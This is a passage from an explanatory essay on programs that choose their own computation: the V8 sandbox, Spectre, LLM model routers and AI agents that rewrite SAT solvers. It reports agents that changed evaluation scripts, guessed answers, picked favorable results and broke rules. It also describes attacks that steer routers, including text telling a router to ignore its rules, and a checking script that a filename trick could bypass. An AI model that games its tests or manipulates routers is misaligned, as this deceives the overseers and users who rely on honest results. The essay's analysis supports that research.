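V8's developers have also tried to make compiler mistakes less harmful. They assume that V8 will sometimes make mistakes, and confine the damage to V8's own part of memory, called the *V8 Sandbox*. Rewriting V8 in a language that prevents memory errors would not be enough, because the compiler could still produce unsafe machine code. The sandbox lies inside the restricted process that displays a page, so an attacker has to get past both barriers.

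The sandbox works by changing how objects refer to one another. Programs normally use a pointer, which is the full memory address of the other object. An attacker who can overwrite a pointer can make it lead anywhere in the process's memory. V8 instead reserves one terabyte of addresses and records how far each object is from the start of that range. It stores this distance in 40 bits, which can hold

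2<sup>40</sup> = 1,099,511,627,776

different values, one for each byte in the terabyte. Whatever number an attacker writes there, it leads to a location inside the sandbox. For an object outside, V8 stores only the number of an entry in a protected table, which contains the real address.

The V8 sandbox's protection does not depend on whether the compiler is correct, just as a timeout can stop a slow query whatever plan the database chose. *The V8 Sandbox* (Groß, 2026) describes this as a change of goal from "compiler correctness to runtime containment". The sandbox slows typical browsing by only about 1 percent.

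Containment is also easier to test. V8's developers assume that an attacker can read and change anything inside the sandbox, so they can give a test program the same powers and look for damage outside. Most of the problems they had found by 2024 were simple. For example, code outside the sandbox might rely on a count stored inside it, which an attacker could have changed. Adding a check fixes such a mistake, and standard tools for preventing memory errors can catch many others.

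The sandbox is still unfinished. In 2025, Groß put it at roughly version 0.95 and wrote that attackers already needed several bugs, "or one really good one", to exploit V8. That year, Big Sleep, a Google AI system that looks for security flaws, found a single flaw that was enough to get around the sandbox. It was in the part of V8 that produces bytecode, and it could make execution jump to the wrong place.

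V8's developers have since built a program that checks that bytecode cannot damage memory outside the sandbox. They plan to use it "where performance allows", according to The Chromium Projects' *Quarterly Updates* (2026). They also have a prototype in which the processor helps enforce the sandbox's boundary.

Even a perfect sandbox would not make the compiled program correct. A page could still calculate the wrong price for an order, and an attacker might still read the site's data inside the sandbox. V8's developers look for such compiler mistakes with a kind of fuzzing that runs the same program in different ways and compares the results, much as database testers compare two forms of a query.

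### Spectre

Optimization can leak secrets even when every result is correct. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors. A processor predicts the outcome of a check and keeps working while it waits for the actual result. If the prediction was wrong, it discards that work and continues from the right place.

Suppose the check tests whether a position lies inside an array. After a wrong guess, the processor may briefly read memory beyond the end of the array. It discards the value, so the program's result is unaffected. But the discarded work may have changed the contents of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Data can be read faster from the cache than from main memory, and an attacker can use these timing differences to work out the secret value. Researchers showed that JavaScript code could carry out this attack.

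Browser developers responded by reducing the precision of the clocks that web pages can read and by running sites in separate processes. Desktop Chrome now separates all sites. On Android, unless Advanced Protection is on, Chrome separates only sites where the user logs in or submits a form, because extra processes take up memory.

The processor, like a compiler that drops a redundant check, was meant to save time without changing what a program does. With Spectre, the program's results were correct, so a test that compared only those results would have passed.

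## Routers that choose a language model for each request

A *model router* chooses which language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will answer each request. Solvers, databases and compilers choose among methods that should all give the same result, but language models often give different answers to the same request. A small model may reply almost at once for a fraction of a cent, while a larger one costs many times as much but gets more hard questions right. The router predicts from the request which model will give a good enough answer at the lowest cost. Some routers instead choose how much a model should reason through the problem before answering.

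In Rice's terms, the request is the instance and the models are the algorithms. A typical router picks the model *m* with the highest value of

*q*(*m*) − *λ* × *c*(*m*)

Here *q* is the predicted quality, such as the probability of a good answer, *c* is the cost, and *λ* sets how much quality the operator will give up to save money. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with weights that range from considering only quality to considering only cost.

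Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per request and a large one costs 6 cents. When asked to summarize an email, the small model has a 90 percent chance of giving a good answer and the large one has a 96 percent chance. For a hard math problem, their chances are 30 and 80 percent.

| Price *λ* | Email, small model | Email, large model | Math, small model | Math, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
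| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.24 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

At a price of 0.01, a good answer is worth 100 cents, and the router sends both requests to the large model. At 0.05, a good answer is worth 20 cents, and the router sends the email to the small model. At 0.20, a good answer is worth 5 cents, and the router sends the math problem to the small model too, although that model will probably get it wrong. The predictions are the same in every row, so the choice changes only because of the price.

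The operator fixes the list of models, so the router, like SATzilla, chooses from a closed set of options. But even when the router works as intended, the optimization is not benign in the sense used here, because saving money can mean giving the user a worse answer.

### How close routers come to a perfect choice

In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 sets of test questions. In one part, the routers chose among 20 small models of similar size, regardless of cost. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores.

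| Way of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 48.8% |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| The best router | 71.9% |
| The best single model for each set of questions | 73.1% |
| A perfect choice for each question | 91.6% |

The last row corresponds to the virtual best solver. By the measure used for SATzilla, the best router left about 83 percent of the gap open, while the winners of the algorithm selection competitions left 37 or 38 percent. The comparison is rough, since those competitions covered other kinds of problems and mostly scored running time. One router scored 61.3 percent, which was worse than the best single model.

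The best router scored slightly below a rule that assigns one model to each set of questions. Li and colleagues conclude that routers may mostly be recognizing a question's subject, such as math or code, rather than what makes it difficult. On questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers picked a correct model only 23 to 25 percent of the time, compared with at most 15 percent for random picks.

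In the other part of the study, the routers chose among 13 leading models from 2025, which differed widely in cost. The best routers were up to 4 percent more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model in that group, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. Several other routers could not match GPT-5's accuracy no matter how much they spent. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7 percent less accurate than GPT-5, but it used its own list of models, so the gap may not be entirely due to its choices.

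Lu and colleagues found the same plateau in a larger comparison of 21 methods on five benchmarks, where the best methods were still 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than a perfect chooser. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, was among the leaders on every benchmark. Two good routers could disagree on as many as 70 percent of questions and still have nearly the same accuracy, because each solved about the same number of questions that the other missed.

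Eight routers improved by an average of only 1.24 percentage points when they were given 13 times as many training questions, a larger network to read them and more thorough training. Lu and colleagues think the routers learn which models are strong overall but not which will succeed on a particular question. Questions that few models could answer made up 9 to 43 percent of each benchmark but accounted for 53 to 81 percent of the shortfall. The wording of a question may not be enough to predict which models will succeed, so Lu and colleagues suggest also giving routers the start of each model's attempt. SATzilla already does something similar when it computes features from brief trial runs.

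Luck explains little of the gap. Lucky runs can inflate a perfect chooser's score, as they can with randomized SAT solvers. But when Lu and colleagues ran the models ten times on one benchmark and used the majority result, the perfect chooser's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which also corrects for luck, estimates that a perfect chooser would make 54 percent fewer errors than the best single model, or match its quality at 85 percent lower cost. However, nobody has shown that a router can achieve most of these gains by reading the request alone.

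### Answers without certificates

Choosing among models would be easier after they had answered, if something could reliably judge the answers. *The Capability Frontier* estimates that a free and perfect judge would reduce errors by 66 percent with one attempt and 82 percent with ten. Such a judge does better than a perfect router that chooses before the models answer, because it can also pick out answers that are right by luck.

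SAT comes close to having a reliable way to judge answers, because a user can run several solvers and accept the first answer whose certificate passes a check. For code, a good set of tests can catch many mistakes. Nothing comparable exists for medical advice or a summary of a long contract, so running five models may leave the user with five answers to compare.

A router's mistakes are also harder to notice than a solver portfolio's. If SATzilla picks the wrong solver, the user waits longer, whereas a router that picks too weak a model may give the user a fluent wrong answer sooner than a correct one would have arrived. To train the router, its builders also need to know which past answers were good, and most real requests, unlike benchmark questions, don't come with correct answers.

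### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router to choose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it required and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continually trained the router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Users' switches and preferences show what they liked, which is weak evidence of quality when users cannot tell whether an answer is right.

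OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told users that they no longer had to choose the right model, and many objected. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that people missed their favorite older models, which some had used as therapists or friends. That complaint was as much about losing the old models as about how the router chose between the new ones.

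The router was also hard to inspect from outside. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4 had already used a router. In *Model selection not being honored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of a later version complained that translations and grammar corrections seemed to go to the fast model even when the user had selected the reasoning model. The user was judging from the answers and may have been wrong. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

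Over the following year, OpenAI gave most of the choice back to users. The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 17, 2025 | Paying users can set how long GPT-5 reasons |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI removes automatic switching to reasoning for Free users and those on Go, a cheap plan |
| March 17, 2026 | Automatic switching becomes an option under "Configure" for paying users |
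| September 14, 2026 | OpenAI retires it for the Plus and Pro plans, except for safety |

OpenAI said it made the December change "to maximize choice". *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, attributes the change to a fall in daily use. In four months, the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent, but fewer people used ChatGPT each day because they preferred quick answers to better ones. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money. Both explanations could be true, since reasoning is slow and expensive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users that slower answers are often better.

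In 2025, OpenAI also used the router for a purpose unrelated to cost, which was to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. That October, after improving how the fast model handled them, OpenAI began sending them to the fast model instead so that users would get help sooner.

By December 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers chose a thinking level themselves, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The levels ran from Instant to Extra High, with separate Pro models on some plans. Free users got a smaller model and could select "Think" for harder questions. Automatic extra thinking remained a setting in ChatGPT Business, and ChatGPT might still switch models when a user reached a usage limit.

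ChatGPT still controlled some of its own computation after OpenAI removed the router. OpenAI had planned from the start to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. In November 2025, it introduced a version of the fast model that reasons a little when a question is harder, and a version of the reasoning model that adjusts its thinking time more precisely. Users now make part of the decision about how much to compute, and the models make the rest internally, which is even harder to observe than the router's choices.

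### Who sets the price

SATzilla's builders and users both want solutions quickly. But a company that sells access to language models for a flat monthly fee pays for every extra second of computation, while the user pays the same whichever model answers. The company still has a reason to give good answers, since unhappy customers leave, but it may value a good answer less than the user does, and would then set a higher price *λ* in the formula.

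*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) defines a "misalignment gap" as the difference between how well off users would be if the router chose what was best for them and how well off they are when it minimizes the provider's costs. The gap is zero if the same choice is best for users and the provider. In one case the paper analyzes, the provider picks the model with the lower cost per successful answer, though the user would prefer the one that succeeds more often.

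The earlier math problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the user keeps asking until the answer is good, and each attempt has the same chance of success. The small model needs about 3.3 attempts on average (1 / 0.3), which cost the provider 3.3 cents. The large model needs 1.25 attempts, which cost 7.5 cents. The provider saves more than half by using the small model, but the user has to read and reject more than two bad answers on average. A user who cannot recognize a bad answer may accept the first one, which costs the provider even less.

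It is less clear whose interests ChatGPT's router served. *RerouteGuard* (2026) cites an estimate that the router saved OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year, yet it increased the use of expensive models among free users. Any estimate of savings depends on what the router is compared with, because a router can cost less than sending every request to a reasoning model and still cost more than leaving nearly everyone on the fast one.

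Letting users choose doesn't entirely remove the conflict, because the provider decides what each option means. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time of two settings for GPT-5.2, saying it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it under the same label until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4.

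At work, the person using a model may not be the one paying for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* describes a setting that let administrators send the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model that used no credits. Employees could still select the full model manually if their workspace allowed it.

### Steering a router

Anyone who can send a request can try to influence the router's choice, much as a web page can influence what a browser compiles. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) describes how to generate text that, when added to almost any request, makes a router very likely to choose the expensive model. Commercial routers were vulnerable too. Operators can tune a router to send a fixed share of expected requests to the expensive model, but manipulated requests could push spending far above what they planned.

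An attacker can also craft an input that makes the router choose a model that is too weak. *RerouteGuard* warns that this can lower the quality of answers or send a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. A closed list of models does not prevent this, because the attacker only needs the router to choose the wrong model from the list.

A user might not need a specially generated string to manipulate the router. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that someone could write in the message that the router should ignore its rules and classify the request as easy. The paper recommends choosing the model based on information the application controls, such as the task type and the customer's account, and never letting the user's text relax the rules. This makes manipulation harder, but it may also make the router less accurate, since the text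 often contains the best evidence of how difficult a request is.

Attackers can gradually manipulate a router that learns from its own past decisions. Like a learning query optimizer, the router gets results only for the options it picked, so early mistakes can affect its later training. An attacker could send many requests, watch which models answer them, and try to bias the next round of training, which would affect routing for all users.

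## SATLUTION: AI agents that rewrite SAT solvers

A router can send a request only to a model on its operator's list, and SATzilla can run only the solvers its builders included. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe SATLUTION, a system that writes new options for itself. They built it mainly at the chip company NVIDIA. Its agents, language models that can edit files and run programs, rewrite whole SAT solvers to make them faster.

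SATLUTION's agents can change any of the hundreds of files that make up a solver. Language models in earlier systems could change much less. AutoSAT and the related AutoModSAT start from a simplified solver and let the model change at most nine of its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide the search (Green, Le Goues and Brown, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, 2026). Yiwen Sun, one of AutoSAT's developers, reports that it beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 test sets and Kissat, one of the strongest current solvers, on 4. According to *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), AutoModSAT generally did better than software that only tunes a solver's numerical settings.

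### One cycle of the loop

Yu and colleagues gave the agents the source code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, along with a summary of how each had performed. The agents then worked in cycles:

1. A planning agent studies the code and earlier results, proposes changes, and writes down why they should help.
2. A coding agent edits the solver.
3. The system compiles the new version and runs it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious mistakes.
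4. The new version tries a larger set of formulas with known answers. Separate programs check each satisfying assignment and each proof of unsatisfiability.
5. If it passes, it runs on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, with 5,000 seconds for each.
6. The agents get the results, which include how many formulas the version solved, how quickly, and how much memory it used.

If a version fails in step 3 or 4, the coding agent gets a description of the error and tries to repair it.

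Step 5 would be impractical on an ordinary computer, where testing a version that solved nothing would take 400 × 5,000 seconds, or about 23 days. SATLUTION used 800 processor nodes, enough to test two versions at once with one formula per node, so a round took at most 83 minutes.

The whole project used about 90,000 processor hours, which Yu and colleagues price at $9,000 to $13,500. Language-model use cost about $1,900 more. They compare this with the months of expert work usually needed for a competitive solver. The comparison is too favorable to the agents because it leaves out the time the researchers spent writing the tests and rules and helping the agents when they got stuck.

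### Beating the 2025 winners

After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues ran the evolved solvers on the 400 formulas from the 2025 competition, which the agents had not used. The official counts in the table come from Codel and colleagues.

| Solver | Solved in the SATLUTION team's runs | Solved in the official competition |
|---|---|---|
| Three best evolved solvers | 347, 345 and 344 | – |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, the official winner | 334 | 327 |
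| Kissat-public, the runner-up | 331 | 321 |

The official counts are lower because the organizers used different machines. The team ran all the solvers in its own tests on the same hardware, so faster computers do not explain the margin of 13 formulas. But outsiders would have trouble repeating the test, because Green and colleagues report that SATLUTION is closed-source. Its developers would have had to publish its code to enter the competition.

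Selection may also explain part of the margin. The three solvers are the best of dozens of versions, and if the team picked them by their 2025 results, some of their lead is luck, as when a query optimizer chooses a plan because its estimate happened to be low. The three scores are close together, which suggests that the lead is not due to a single lucky version.

Codel and colleagues report that only 184 of the 400 formulas in the 2025 competition were submitted that year, and the rest came from earlier submissions. SATLUTION's result is good evidence that its improvements carry over from one year's competition to the next, but weaker evidence that they would help a company whose formulas look nothing like the competition's.

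Yu and colleagues describe the official winners as human-designed, but Green and colleagues note that the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB had also used language models to improve an existing solver. SATLUTION's lead over the official winner is therefore partly a lead over another AI-assisted solver.

Progress was fastest in the first 5 to 10 cycles, when the agents combined the strengths of the five original solvers. Many later changes gave the solver more control over its own work. For example, the agents added a controller for *vivification*, a step that shortens clauses. Vivification helps to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, but the time it takes can slow the search for a satisfying assignment. The controller measures how much the step is achieving during the run and adjusts the effort. Similar controllers decide when to restart the search and which clauses to delete. They try different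 settings and favor those that have worked well, much as SkinnerDB does with join orders.

Some of the original solvers already used this approach to choose between search heuristics. It fits Branwen's prediction that programs do better when they make more of their own choices, but the evidence is weak. The agents added more than 10,000 lines of code, and the changes depend on one another so heavily that Yu and colleagues could not easily measure what each contributed.

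### Crashes, guesses and weakened proofs

Over the 70 cycles, 11 versions crashed on some formulas, 4 gave answers or proofs that failed the checks, and 9 became much slower. If no version is counted twice, about a third of the versions had one of these problems. The tests caught them, and the agents did not build on the faulty versions.

The agents had done much worse in a preliminary experiment without fixed rules. Of its 20 cycles, 7 failed and 8 produced much weaker solvers. Some versions stopped early and guessed that a formula was satisfiable. Others left out work needed for a valid proof. Yu and colleagues describe the weakened proofs as accidental.

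A solver can appear to improve by guessing if nobody checks its answers. Suppose it cannot settle 60 of 400 formulas in time, and half of those 60 are satisfiable. A version that prints "satisfiable" just before time runs out would appear to solve 30 more formulas, more than twice the margin by which SATLUTION beat the 2025 winner. A checker that requires the satisfying assignment would reject all 60 guesses.

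Comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the rules, because the team was also improving its tests. At first it checked answers only after a full run, so a simple mistake could waste an hour and a half and give the agents misleading feedback. After the team added the checks in steps 3 and 4, no version that passed them gave a wrong answer on the competition's formulas.

The agents also needed more help than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title implies. They often struggled when Yu and colleagues let them run without supervision, and people had to step in to deal with wrong answers and memory errors. In the later stages, people also suggested the broad ideas and left the agents to implement them.

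### Rules the agents could revise

Almost any C or C++ program was a possible solver, so SATLUTION's option set limited it little compared with other restraints.

| Restraint | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| No portfolios or parallel solvers | Running several existing solvers instead of improving one |
| No code written for particular formulas | Memorizing the 2024 test set |
| Separate programs check answers and proofs | Wrong results that look like fast ones |
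| People write the evaluator | Agents deciding how to score their own work |
| Agents do not see PAR-2 until after cycle 33 | Tricks aimed at the competition's score |

People also wrote the first rulebase, a set of instructions that covered these restraints, basic facts about SAT solving, and safe programming. The agents could revise part of it. After each cycle, software reviewed the errors and proposed changes to the rules, such as forbidding a piece of code, with an explanation, or requiring another test before the next full run. It saved each version of the rules.

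The agents could thus make a lasting rule against a mistake they had made. Yu and colleagues found that agents did consistently worse with no fixed rules, or with only the rules they had developed themselves. The researchers call the combination of fixed and revised rules essential, but they give no figures for a run with fixed rules alone, so it is unclear how much the revisions added.

Rules of this kind can be crude. One sample script searches the solver's files for certain memory commands and reports a violation if it finds any. It skips every file with "kissat" in its name or folder, so an agent could get a forbidden command past the script by putting "kissat" in the file name. The script would also flag the word "free" in a comment, where it is harmless.

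The proof checker is a separate safeguard that does not depend on the rulebase. An agent that wrote itself a bad rule might waste many cycles on slow or broken solvers, but the checker would still reject any false proof. This protection lasts as long as the agents cannot change the checker or the software that runs it.

### How the score shaped the solver

Yu and colleagues withheld PAR-2 at first because they wanted the agents to improve the solver in general and feared that a clear competition score would encourage strange optimizations. In the early cycles, the agents relied mainly on the number of formulas solved and concentrated on unsatisfiable ones. After the agents received PAR-2 and more detailed timings, they turned to solving medium and hard satisfiable formulas faster.

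Yu and colleagues calculated that satisfiable formulas carry slightly more weight in the overall PAR-2 score, which favors solvers that do well on them. In the official 2025 results, for example, AE-Kissat-MAB solved ten more satisfiable formulas than the runner-up and four fewer unsatisfiable ones, and its PAR-2 on satisfiable formulas was about half the runner-up's.

A user who mostly needs proofs that a chip design has no errors might prefer a solver that does better on unsatisfiable formulas. The change of feedback could have made SATLUTION's work less useful to that user, although every answer remained correct. While PAR-2 was withheld, the agents still aimed at a score, the number of solved formulas. Yu and colleagues did not report a run in which the agents saw PAR-2 from the start, so nobody knows which tricks the delay prevented.

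### When agents edit the test

*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) describes another solver project, in which language-model agents designed solvers for a particular kind of satisfiable formula. In preliminary experiments with few restrictions, the agents sometimes "cheated" by changing the scripts that evaluated their work. They also picked out favorable results and drifted away from their assigned goal. The researchers then gave each agent a fixed role and limited what it could change.

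Green and colleagues cite similar behavior in other projects where language models try to speed up code. Some agents exploited weaknesses in the software that tested them. Others replaced a complete search with an approximation, which returned wrong answers in the correct format.

Certificates offer only partial protection against this, because checking them can expose a wrong answer but can't verify a reported running time. An agent that can edit the program that measures running time can make a correct but slow solver appear fast. The remedy is to time the solver on a machine the agent can't access.

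A score can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. Zhang and colleagues wanted solvers that were fast on large formulas, but testing every design on such formulas would have taken too long. An expert therefore wrote a first objective that fitted curves to each solver's results to predict its performance on formulas with 2,000 variables. One design's results on small formulas happened to follow a smooth curve almost perfectly, and it ranked second of 414, although no one had tested it on formulas with more than 320 variables.

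### Agents that revise the objective

To reduce their dependence on any one score, Zhang and colleagues had an agent write new objectives as the search went on. It wrote most of the 42 objectives in the final collection. Each objective ranks all the solvers, and the system combines the rankings in a weighted vote. Before adjustments, the weight of an objective is proportional to

max(*τ*, 0) × 0.9<sup>*a*</sup>

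Here *a* is the objective's age in rounds, and *τ* measures how well its ranking of the solvers agrees with the other objectives' rankings. To compare two objectives, the system counts the pairs of solvers they rank in the same order, subtracts the number they rank in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Four solvers make six pairs, so two objectives that agree on five of them score (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. An objective's *τ* is the median of its scores against the others. An objective with a *τ* of 0.6 has a relative weight of 0.6 when new and about 0.21 after ten rounds. An objective that mostly disagrees with the others gets no weight.

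The combined vote moved the overrated solver from 2nd place to 172nd. But agreement among objectives doesn't prove that they are good, because if an agent writes many with the same flaw, they will agree with one another and outvote a better one. A supervising agent can change the weights, but in this project it used the same language model as the agent that wrote the objectives, so it may have missed the same flaws.

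On formulas with 2,560 variables, the best solver from this search took a median of about 655,000 steps. The tuned solver it started from had solved fewer than half the formulas after 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times higher. Both solvers simulate a physical system whose stable states correspond to satisfying assignments. This comparison does not show that the new solver is faster than an ordinary solver such as Kissat.

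Zhang and colleagues also tested whether revising the objectives had helped. They compared searches by the size of the largest formulas for which a solver could finish more than half of 100 test cases within a set budget. Every search started from a solver that could handle formulas with 453 variables.

| Objective during the search | Largest formulas solved |
|---|---|
| Revised objectives, with the supervising agent | 1,280 variables |
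| Revised objectives, without the supervising agent | 905 variables |
| The expert's fixed objective, first run | 2,560 variables |
| The expert's fixed objective, second run | 640 variables |

Runs with the expert's fixed objective produced both the best and the worst result in the table, as well as the fastest solver in the study. Revising the objectives may make a search more reliable, but one or two runs of each kind are too few to tell. People set the overall goal and chose the measure used in the table, and the agents could revise only the scores that guided the search.

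### Writing solvers from scratch

By 2026, agents no longer needed an existing solver to start from. Green and colleagues used a coding agent to write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, each from one kind of problem. On average, a solver took an hour and a half to write and cost $37. One of them recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard. It can show that such a formula is unsatisfiable by checking that there are more rooks than rows, while a general solver might have to search a huge number of positions.

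The agents' solvers beat the best of four recent competition winners on 121 of the 189 families. On average they were about 12 times faster, or 5 times faster including the time to check the results. For one family, the agent's solver was 917 times faster at solving but slower once checking was included, because the agent had found a quick way to produce a proof that was very slow to check. Its instructions had rewarded fast solving without counting the checking time.

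To keep the tests out of the agents' reach, Green and colleagues ran each solver on an outside server and showed the agents results for only 80 percent of the formulas. The other 20 percent served as the final test. The agents had no general internet access, because they might have found the hidden formulas online. The researchers still found seven runs that broke the rules when they audited every run, and they repeated those seven.

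The researchers also tried each solver on families it was not written for. Most correctly gave no answer. One solver for circuit-routing problems made a mistake because it could lose a minus sign when a very long input line crossed the edge of its memory buffer. This turned "not x" into "x", so the solver worked on a different formula, and the checker rejected its result. The checker also rejected six correct results because of a bug in a program that prepares proofs for checking. A bug of that kind wastes time but does not make the checker accept a wrong answer.

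Agents have also written solvers for SMT, an extension of SAT that can handle conditions about numbers. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes one, written entirely by agents in about a month, that beat the winner of its category in the 2026 SMT competition. According to the paper, the language model may have copied parts of existing solvers in its training data, a concern that applies to SATLUTION too. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a similar project, in which proofs were the hardest part. The agent needed a lot of human guidance to make its solver produce them, and the solver still failed to do so for some problems. SATLUTION's agents had an easier task because they began with solvers that could already write proofs.

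### Separate prizes for AI

In 2026, the SAT Competition created sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers within its main, experimental, parallel and cloud tracks. These solvers follow the same rules as the others but cannot win the regular prizes. The best in each track receives a separate award. AE-Kissat-MAB, the 2025 winner, would probably have had to enter as an AI-tuned solver under this system.

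The distinction depends partly on what entrants disclose. Schreiber and colleagues state in their description of the 2026 version of MallobSat that nobody used AI to tune their code and that it contains no lines written by autonomous AI systems. It may not be possible to check these claims from the finished source code.

Results for the AI sub-tracks are hard to find. SAtRes's summary covers the regular winners but not the sub-tracks. Green and colleagues write that a solver assembled from more than a hundred of their early specialists "won the SAT track" in 2026. They don't specify whether this was an AI sub-track or the competition's separate ranking for satisfiable formulas, also called "SAT".

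Their entry resembles a portfolio, but the rules exempt teams that wrote all their own code. The organizers restrict portfolios to protect the supply of new solvers, but new solvers are no longer scarce at $37 each. New methods may be scarce, because Green and colleagues found that their agents' solvers used no new algorithms. The agents had chosen well from decades of published research and adapted it to each family.

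## Are solvers and planners fair precedents for capable AI?

For about fifty years, people have run programs that search enormous numbers of possibilities. Nobody seems to have reported a SAT solver, query optimizer or compiler that tried to get more computers for itself or to stop anyone from switching it off. A solver that reaches its time limit stops, even if another minute would have produced the answer. If skillful search were enough to make a program seek resources or resist interruption, engineers should have seen signs of this by now.

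Chess engines strengthen this argument. They have played better than any human for about two decades, and they still only choose moves. This fits Karnofsky's view. It can't refute Bostrom's, but it suggests that great skill in a narrow field is not enough to produce the behavior he feared.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow goes further in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks of any computer as a device that follows simple instructions and has no desires. Simple instructions can produce behavior that nobody can predict from the code, but Fortnow warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it wants something. Commenters asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, computation can produce something that at least appears to have desires.

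The commenters have a point, because a program can do almost anything while following instructions. Computer worms, which have spread from machine to machine since the 1980s, also follow instructions. They take over computers because people wrote them to, and they need very little intelligence to do it. So the record includes programs that seek resources, but none that began to do so because they got better at searching.

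### Solving a problem and changing the world

Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, argues that people use the word both for something that solves a computational problem, such as a SAT solver, and for something that reliably pushes the world around it in some direction, such as a person.

A system can run a search without being able to steer toward a result, or the reverse. If someone connects a solver's output to the controls of a video game, there is no reason to expect the character to make progress. A very simple reinforcement-learning program can learn to steer the game toward a result without ever running a search, by keeping a table of how well each action has worked in each situation.

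Skalse accuses Bostrom of an "unexplained jump" between the two senses. Bostrom's passage moves from software that manages its own search to software that removes people who might interrupt it. Skalse compares a computer that solves very large problems quickly with one that solves problems and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first computer might be the better solver, so resisting shutdown is not just a more advanced stage of the same skill.

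### A formula that describes the world

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that the difference is what the optimizer knows about its environment. Suppose someone wrote the workings of the world as a SAT formula and asked an extremely powerful solver for actions that achieve a goal. Shah thought this solver would look like an optimizer of the world.

A tiny version shows what would happen. A robot has to deliver a parcel, and the formula has three variables: *d* (the parcel arrives), *g* (a guard is at the door) and *l* (someone has locked the guard in another room). It has three clauses:

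- *d*: the parcel must arrive.
- not *g* or not *d*: a guard at the door would stop the delivery.
- *g* or *l*: the guard will be at the door unless locked in.

The only solution sets *d* to true, *g* to false and *l* to true, so the plan is to lock up the guard. A certificate checker would accept this assignment because it satisfies every clause. But the solver does not carry out the plan, and it would find the same assignment if the letters stood for parts of a chip.

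One commenter replied to Shah that a solver could be arbitrarily good at such formulas, for instance by trying every assignment on a huge computer, without acting on its surroundings. When another commenter asked about a solver that finds plans but doesn't carry them out, Shah agreed that it seemed more like a problem solver.

A solver's formula could include a variable for the power supply of the computer running it. The solver might return a plan to protect the power supply, but it would still stop if someone pulled the plug, because its code makes no use of what the variables mean. The harm would come from a robot that carried out every plan the solver returned. Solvers are therefore a good precedent for search that only returns a result, but a poor one for search connected to a detailed model of the world and to machines that act in it.

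### When the clock is part of the world

Some commenters rejected Skalse's distinction altogether, because a real solver runs on a physical computer and so always changes its surroundings a little. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* similarly denies that there is a hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. But a system optimizes its environment only if it systematically brings about some state of that environment, and a computer that warms a room as a side effect is not searching for ways to make it warmer.

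A commenter on Skalse's post raises a more specific worry. Suppose a powerful program searches for whichever other program will answer a question soonest. One candidate might make the computer emit radio signals, use them to reach the internet, steal money and buy faster hardware. If that candidate would finish first, the search would favor it, even though speed was the only goal anyone had given the program. The commenter suggests scoring candidates with a fixed formula that estimates their speed, so that changes to the outside world cannot improve the score.

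Traditional query optimizers judge plans by a cost formula, so nothing outside the formula can make a plan look better. Bao and SATLUTION use measured running times instead, which reward anything that lowers the measured time, including changes to how it is measured. This does little damage in Bao, which can only choose hints for the optimizer. The risk is practical for agents that can edit files, since some agents in Zhang and colleagues' solver project changed the scripts that evaluated their work.

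### A learning query optimizer as a controller

Abram Demski, who also works on AI safety, makes a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A *selection* process can try many options, get feedback on each, and output only the best. A *control* process follows a single path, as a guided missile does, so every decision affects the result. A chess program does both, because it searches through many moves but can't take back the one it plays.

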